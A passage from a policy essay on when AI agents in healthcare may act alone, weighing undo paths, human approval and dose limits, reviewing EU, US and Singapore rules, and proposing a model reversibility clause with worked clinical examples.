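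Doctors face this trade-off with early prostate cancer, where monitoring a patient keeps the choice of treatment open. A British trial compared monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy in 1,643 men, and Freddie Hamdy and colleagues reported the 15-year results in 2023. Between 2% and 3% of the men in each group had died of the cancer. About a quarter of the monitored men were alive and had never needed treatment, which spared them the risk of incontinence and impotence. But the cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, compared with about 5% in the other groups.

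When new information is expected, option value is a reason for an AI agent to choose the more reversible version of an action. If a doctor doesn't know whether a patient can tolerate a drug that slows the heart, the agent could propose esmolol, which wears off within minutes, before a longer-acting drug. A 30-day supply of a blood thinner likewise has option value only if a blood test or visit is due within the month.

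### Does easy undo make people less careful?

People may take less care to avoid a mistake if they know they can reverse it. Some laboratory evidence supports this. In 1999 the psychologists Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne reported experiments in which computer users planned their steps more carefully when mistakes were harder to correct. But these were set exercises, and a doctor ordering a drug for a sick patient has other reasons to be careful.

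The evidence from hospitals is thinner and mostly concerns clinicians relying on other checks, as one clinician in Garrod and colleagues' review relied on the pharmacist. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, the 2016 report on the emergency department's identity check, suggests that some doctors may have copied the patient's initials and birth year from the chart behind the box without thinking about who the patient was. The benefit of Green and colleagues' confirmation box shrank from 30% to 24.8% over two years, possibly because of habit, but most of it lasted.

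Ignoring an alert isn't good evidence of carelessness either. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts recommending changes to blood pressure treatment. Their most common reasons included wanting to measure the pressure again or talk to the patient first, which suggests they had considered the advice.

So the claim is plausible but weakly supported. To test it, a hospital could randomly give some clinicians a visible cancel button with a ten-minute hold and compare how many wrong orders each group places. The researchers would have to review a sample of all the orders, including those nobody cancelled, rather than rely on retract-and-reorder counts, which the button could raise just by making it easier to cancel.

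In the model, when an uncorrected mistake does $500 of harm, undo becomes worse than having no safeguard if it makes people careless enough to raise the error rate from 1% to more than about 1.4%. It remains cheaper than asking first until the error rate reaches about 2.7%. Near the break-even point between undo and asking first, even a tiny increase in the error rate could make asking first the better choice.

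The people who manage an AI agent may become less careful if its actions can be undone. They could test updates less before installing them, or let the agent prescribe more drugs, assuming that staff will reverse any mistakes. Suppose an uncorrected mistake does $3,000 of harm and a hospital believes that its staff reverse 60% of mistakes in time. Acting with undo appears to cost $13.70 per action, slightly less than the $14.00 for asking first, so the hospital removes the approval step. If staff reverse only 15%, each action actually costs $26.30. Removing the approval step then costs the hospital and its patients an extra $12.30 per action, about 25 times the price of the undo system. A hospital should therefore measure how many mistakes its staff reverse in time before it removes an approval step, and measure again after any change to staffing or software.

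## How should a conditional reversibility requirement be written?

Regulators could require hospitals to make that measurement before an AI system acts alone, as part of a conditional reversibility requirement. Under such a requirement, hospitals must have a way to undo the AI's action where that is feasible and a different safeguard where it is not. The EU, the United States and Singapore already have rules or guidance that contain parts of one.

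### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. One of these is human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in full. The supplier has to make sure that the people overseeing a system can:

- understand its limits and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
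- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Suppliers must provide these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The supplier can build the safeguards into the system, tell the hospital what to put in place, or both.

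Reversing an output does not necessarily reverse its effects. In the potassium case, the output was the order for Mrs Baker, and cancelling it couldn't help her once the drip had run. A supplier could therefore arguably satisfy the wording with a button that always cancels an order in the record, even if the cancellation usually comes too late to help the patient.

A regulator could read more into Article 14, because the aim of oversight under it is to prevent or minimise risks to health, and a button that changes only the record does little to reduce those risks. But the article sets no time limit for a reversal and doesn't require anyone to test one. It is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. EU lawmakers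 were evidently willing to require approval before action, but Article 14 contains no such requirement for drugs or surgery.

### When the duty will apply to medical AI

No medical AI system has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

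For AI in medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. An AI-based device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The vast majority need this assessment, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Industry groups asked unsuccessfully for medical devices to be subject only to device law.

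Stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that these include systems that govern access to essential services. This group covers software that decides who qualifies for public healthcare benefits, as the Arkansas algorithm did, and software that triages emergency patients.

Many older systems will be exempt from the duty. If a supplier has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. A company that first sells an AI-controlled infusion pump in July 2028 could still be selling it under this exemption years later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and these may include some systems in public hospitals.

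The duty could also change before it starts. The European Commission can now limit parts of the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal that would make device law the main framework and leave the AI Act a small role. If it passes, device law would be the natural place for a European rule on undoing medical actions.

The high-risk label is also a poor guide to which actions people can undo. An agent that only sends appointment reminders probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but nobody could take back the text from which Ms Jones's father learned about her appointment.

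### Policy in the United States and Singapore

A 2016 US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's control. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), two of the conditions are that the software supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and that the professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations instead of relying primarily on the software.

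The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance it issued on 29 January to replace the 6 January version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the January revision treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a clinician can review the software's reasoning, but doesn't define which decisions are "time-critical". According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

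This legal test concerns what a clinician can check before acting, so it doesn't settle whether anyone can reverse the action. Software that advises removing a kidney could pass by giving the surgeon a week to review the advice. An agent that places orders autonomously would have trouble passing, because it leaves the clinician no recommendation to review. The FDA could then regulate the agent if it otherwise meets the definition of a device. For devices that adjust treatment automatically, the FDA's separate closed-loop guidance is more useful, because it recommends dose caps and tested fallback modes.

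Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, which Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls the first of its kind in the world. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in its risk, along with its range of actions and autonomy. It advises organisations to require human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

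IMDA also acknowledges in the framework that people can't continuously watch everything agents do. The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to auditing some of them afterwards. At the level just below full autonomy, a person approves only critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. IMDA recommends auditing whether oversight still works, and in its May update it added monitoring of how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

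The framework is voluntary and covers every industry. A hospital that adopted it would still have to work out which of its own actions are irreversible and when each one becomes irreversible.

### How much should an agent do alone?

The clinical review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that the reversibility and consequences of an action should limit an agent's move from advising to acting. It also proposes judging agents on whether they fail "detectably and recoverably" when information is missing or wrong. An agent that performs well with complete and correct information could still fail that test. To apply the test, hospitals would have to report how often staff intervened, how severe the failures were and what happened after the agent misused a tool.

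Clinicians often distinguish between administrative and clinical work when considering what to delegate to an AI agent. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany. The participants were generally open to delegating scheduling, documentation and coordination, but more worried about tasks that involve risk or judgement. They expected to remain responsible for whatever the agent did. Several thought that checking its work would take up some of the time it saved, and one nurse expected to keep thinking about the agent after going home.

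Most participants were predicting the effects of systems they had never used, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to volunteer. The distinction between administrative and clinical actions is also only a rough guide to reversibility. A reminder sent to the wrong person can't be unsent, even though it is administrative, while a blood test is clinical but easy to cancel before the nurse arrives. Still, Mache and colleagues make a strong argument that clinicians can't reasonably take full responsibility for actions they can't adequately observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct.

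A third position is that autonomous AI should be compared with the care available locally, which for some patients is none. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) reached this conclusion in a February 2026 report on a workshop it held in Washington in November 2025. The workshop was for leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. Only about one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control, and only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. One participant warned that "setting unrealistic evidence bars risks denying care to the people who need it most."

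The report describes four levels of autonomy, using prescriptions for high blood pressure as its example:

| Level | What the AI does | Use and evidence in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistive | Displays blood pressure trends, and a clinician decides whether to change the medication | Most existing tools are at level 1 or 2; trials found better adherence to guidelines and modest falls in blood pressure |
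| 2, semi-autonomous | Recommends a change, which a clinician must approve | As for level 1 |
| 3, supervised autonomy | Tells patients to change their dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a safety threshold is crossed | Limited use; blood pressure fell in pilots of automated coaching |
| 4, full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions without a clinician's oversight | Hypothetical; no product with FDA clearance worked without oversight |

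The evidence for level 3 is weaker than it looks. The study that PHTI cites tested lifestyle advice and had no control group, so it provides little evidence about letting software change a dose. Some workshop participants would also profit from wider use of AI, and readers can't tell who held which view because the speakers were anonymous.

The levels describe how closely a clinician supervises the AI, but they don't show whether anyone can undo a mistake. A level 4 system's prescription for a mild skin cream could be much easier to correct than an injection given on a level 2 system's advice. A rule therefore needs to be based on each action as well as the system's level.

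### A model clause

The draft below is for operators, meaning any hospital, clinic, insurer or company that lets an AI system act without approval.

1. The operator lists each type of action that the system may take alone, the setting, and the furthest point the action can reach: the record, the process of care, the patient's body or someone outside the organisation.
2. The operator measures the undo window for each action in that setting, and states the time within which no more than 5% of such actions become impossible to restore.
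3. Someone on duty throughout that time has the authority and the means to reverse the action without asking anyone else.
4. The operator tests the whole reversal before launch, and again after any important change to software or staffing.
5. In tests with planted mistakes, staff or software notice and reverse a required share within the stated time. The regulator sets the share, and sets it higher for actions that can kill or permanently injure.
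6. If the operator can't meet points 2 to 5, it must have a person approve each action first, limit the harm the action can do, or not let the system take it. Approvers have to pass a test with planted mistakes too.
7. In an emergency, the system may take an action from a list that clinicians have agreed in advance, in the smallest useful amount, and must alert a named clinician at once.

Point 2 uses a short window because an average would mislead. If patients collect a drug after eight hours on average, some still collect it within minutes. Suppose that only 5% of windows close within the stated time, and that the operator reverses 95% of mistakes within it. Even if the two kinds of failure never affect the same patient, the overall result is

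*share of mistakes undone ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 90%*

Few operators would reverse 95% of planted mistakes, because reviewers miss so many. The regulator could accept a lower share for minor actions. In the earlier cost model, approval prevented more harm than undo only if approvers stopped a larger share of mistakes than staff reversed. The required share should therefore be at least the share that good approvers stop when tested on the same planted mistakes.

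The test in point 4 has to check the result where the action takes effect. For a cancelled drip, the tester should check that the bag has left the ward, whatever the screen shows. The test should also cover a colleague's later edit, a pharmacy that refuses the cancellation, and a night shift. When testers plant mistakes on a working ward, they should use dummy patients or stand by to withdraw any order that nobody catches.

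The three options in point 6 suit different actions. Approval works for actions that can wait and are few enough for someone to read properly. Limits on harm are better for fast or frequent actions. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends fixed limits that the AI model can't override, such as code that blocks any potassium order for a patient whose level is above 5.5 mEq/L. That limit wouldn't have protected Mrs Baker, whose level was normal, but a second limit based on kidney function could have. The operator therefore has to choose limits by working through the mistakes the agent could plausibly make.

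The list in point 7 must exist before an emergency, or an operator could avoid the other points by calling every action urgent. It might include the first dose of an antibiotic for a patient in septic shock.

### A blood test, a blood thinner and an insulin dose

The clause leads to a different safeguard in each of these cases:

| | Routine blood test on a ward | Renewal of apixaban | Dose from an insulin pump |
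|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest point reached | The body, through a needle stick | The body | The body |
| When the window closes | When the nurse draws the blood | When the patient collects the tablets | At delivery |
| Who can reverse it before then | The nurse or doctor on duty | The prescriber or the pharmacist | Nobody |
| Safeguard | Undo path | Approval | Limits on the dose |

Suppose an agent orders blood tests at 8 p.m. each day for the next morning, and nurses draw no more than 5% of the samples before 5 a.m. The stated time is then nine hours. In a test, the night staff cancel 80 of 100 planted mistakes before anyone draws blood. The regulator requires 70, so the agent may order these tests on its own.

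In the emergency department, a nurse may draw the blood within five minutes, and the same staff might catch only ten of the 100, so the agent would fail point 5. Requiring approval would use up some of the time that Singh and colleagues hoped to save by letting software order tests at triage. A limit on harm is better here, because the usual harm from a mistake is a needle stick. The hospital could let the agent order only common blood and urine tests, with one blood draw per visit. The agent would still need approval for a CT scan or a biopsy.

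The renewal of apixaban fails at point 2. Some patients are already waiting at the counter, so the stated time might be only 15 minutes. A doctor should therefore approve the renewal first, with the patient's blood results and hospital letters on the screen. In Mr Foster's case, the letter about his ulcer would have mattered most. The conditions Utah's AI office proposed for blood thinners would not require approval every time.

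Most patients can wait a day for that approval, but not someone who has just taken their last tablet. Point 7 would let the system send a three-day supply while a doctor checks the request. Mr Foster would then have gone home with six tablets instead of 180. Six tablets could still make an ulcer bleed, so the emergency list should exclude anyone who reports bleeding or a recent hospital stay.

Nobody can approve every decision an insulin pump makes or take back a dose, so the remaining option is to limit what the pump can do. When Ms Grant's sensor failed, her glucose was 9.0 mmol/l and the pump gave her four units of insulin, each of which lowers her glucose by 2. If the pump had capped active insulin from such corrections at two units, her glucose would have fallen to 5.0, which is normal, instead of towards 1.0. But if her glucose really had been 14, she would have needed all four units,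 and the cap would have made the pump wait for the first two to wear off before giving the rest.

The result for insulin would be different on a hospital ward. If an agent orders a single injection that a nurse will give in half an hour, a doctor has time to approve it.

### Objections to the clause

The most practical objection is that reversibility depends on the setting. An order can be cancellable for hours on one ward and seconds on another. People can also disagree about reversibility within one setting, as Sufi's review of the draft tool ratings showed. The clause addresses this by requiring a measured time for each setting instead of a label for each tool. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* likewise expects approval thresholds to vary with the setting, the institution and the maturity of the system.

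Measurement costs money, which a large hospital can afford more easily than a village clinic. A regulator could help by publishing cautious default times for common actions and letting operators use longer ones if their data justify them. The defaults would sometimes be too long, for instance at a clinic with an unusually fast pharmacy, so operators should have to report any case in which a reversal came too late.

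A hospital might also claim to comply when nobody is ready to use the undo path. For example, it might buy software with a cancel button and name a night manager who never looks at the screen. The planted mistakes in point 5 are the main defence against this. The override rates that IMDA recommends monitoring are also useful, but a low rate is ambiguous because the agent may be very good or staff may have stopped checking it. If staff also miss most of the planted mistakes, the hospital can tell that they have stopped checking.

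Planted mistakes are often easier to spot than real ones, as the studies of AI checkers suggested, and staff may be more alert if they know a test is under way. The measured share is therefore likely to be too high. Operators should base some planted mistakes on real incidents, including ones where the record was misleading, and regulators should set the required share somewhat higher to allow for this.

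Approval can also be a mere formality. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. A nurse interviewed by Mache and colleagues feared that people would stop questioning a system "because it usually works". The experiment with AI-drafted messages suggests that this fear is realistic.

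Point 6 therefore requires approvers to pass the same kind of test. If they stop only a third of the planted mistakes, the operator can't count their approval as a safeguard. It could instead send them fewer requests, show them the patient's results before the agent's choice, or limit the action. Mache and colleagues warn that oversight can be technically possible but too demanding to work, so the number of requests per shift matters as much as the training. The legal duty should fall on the operator, because otherwise a hospital could give a nurse 300 approvals a night and blame the nurse for the one that went wrong.

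PHTI's report notes that people can't review every message from a mental health chatbot, or every step of an agent's reasoning, and suggests that AI should help with the monitoring. Point 5 of the clause allows detection by software, but the software would have to catch the planted mistakes too, and preferably ones that the agent's own checks miss.

The hardest objection to answer is that strict rules could deny people care. Suppose 1,000 people have high blood pressure and few of them can see a doctor. An AI system could adjust their medication with no safeguard, with a doctor's approval for each change, or with a limit that allows only small dose increases. The local doctors have time to supervise only 400 of them.

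| Safeguard | Patients treated | Extra patients with controlled blood pressure | Serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250 | 10 |
| Approval | 400 | 100 | 2 |
| Small dose increases only | 1,000 | 200 | 3 |

Requiring approval would leave 600 people without treatment, as the workshop's participants feared. But the clause also allows the third option, which reaches everyone. Compared with that option, removing the limit would control blood pressure in another 50 patients and cause seven more serious mistakes. People could reasonably disagree about whether the added benefit justifies the added harm, but the choice is much less stark than one between AI care and no care.

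Comparing AI with the care people now receive is a good way to decide whether to offer it at all. But the comparison doesn't justify leaving out a safeguard that costs little, because a service that is better than nothing can still injure people it could have protected. One workshop participant pointed out that "cars cannot be sold without seatbelts" and asked what the equivalent would be for AI in healthcare.

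Sometimes no affordable safeguard will meet the clause, and patients would go without treatment if the service were refused. A regulator could then grant a temporary exemption for a named service, provided that the operator tells patients about the missing safeguard, compares their results with those of similar people without the service, and stops the service if its patients do worse. The exemption should have an end date, because otherwise people in places with few doctors could be left permanently with a less safe version of the service than people elsewhere receive.
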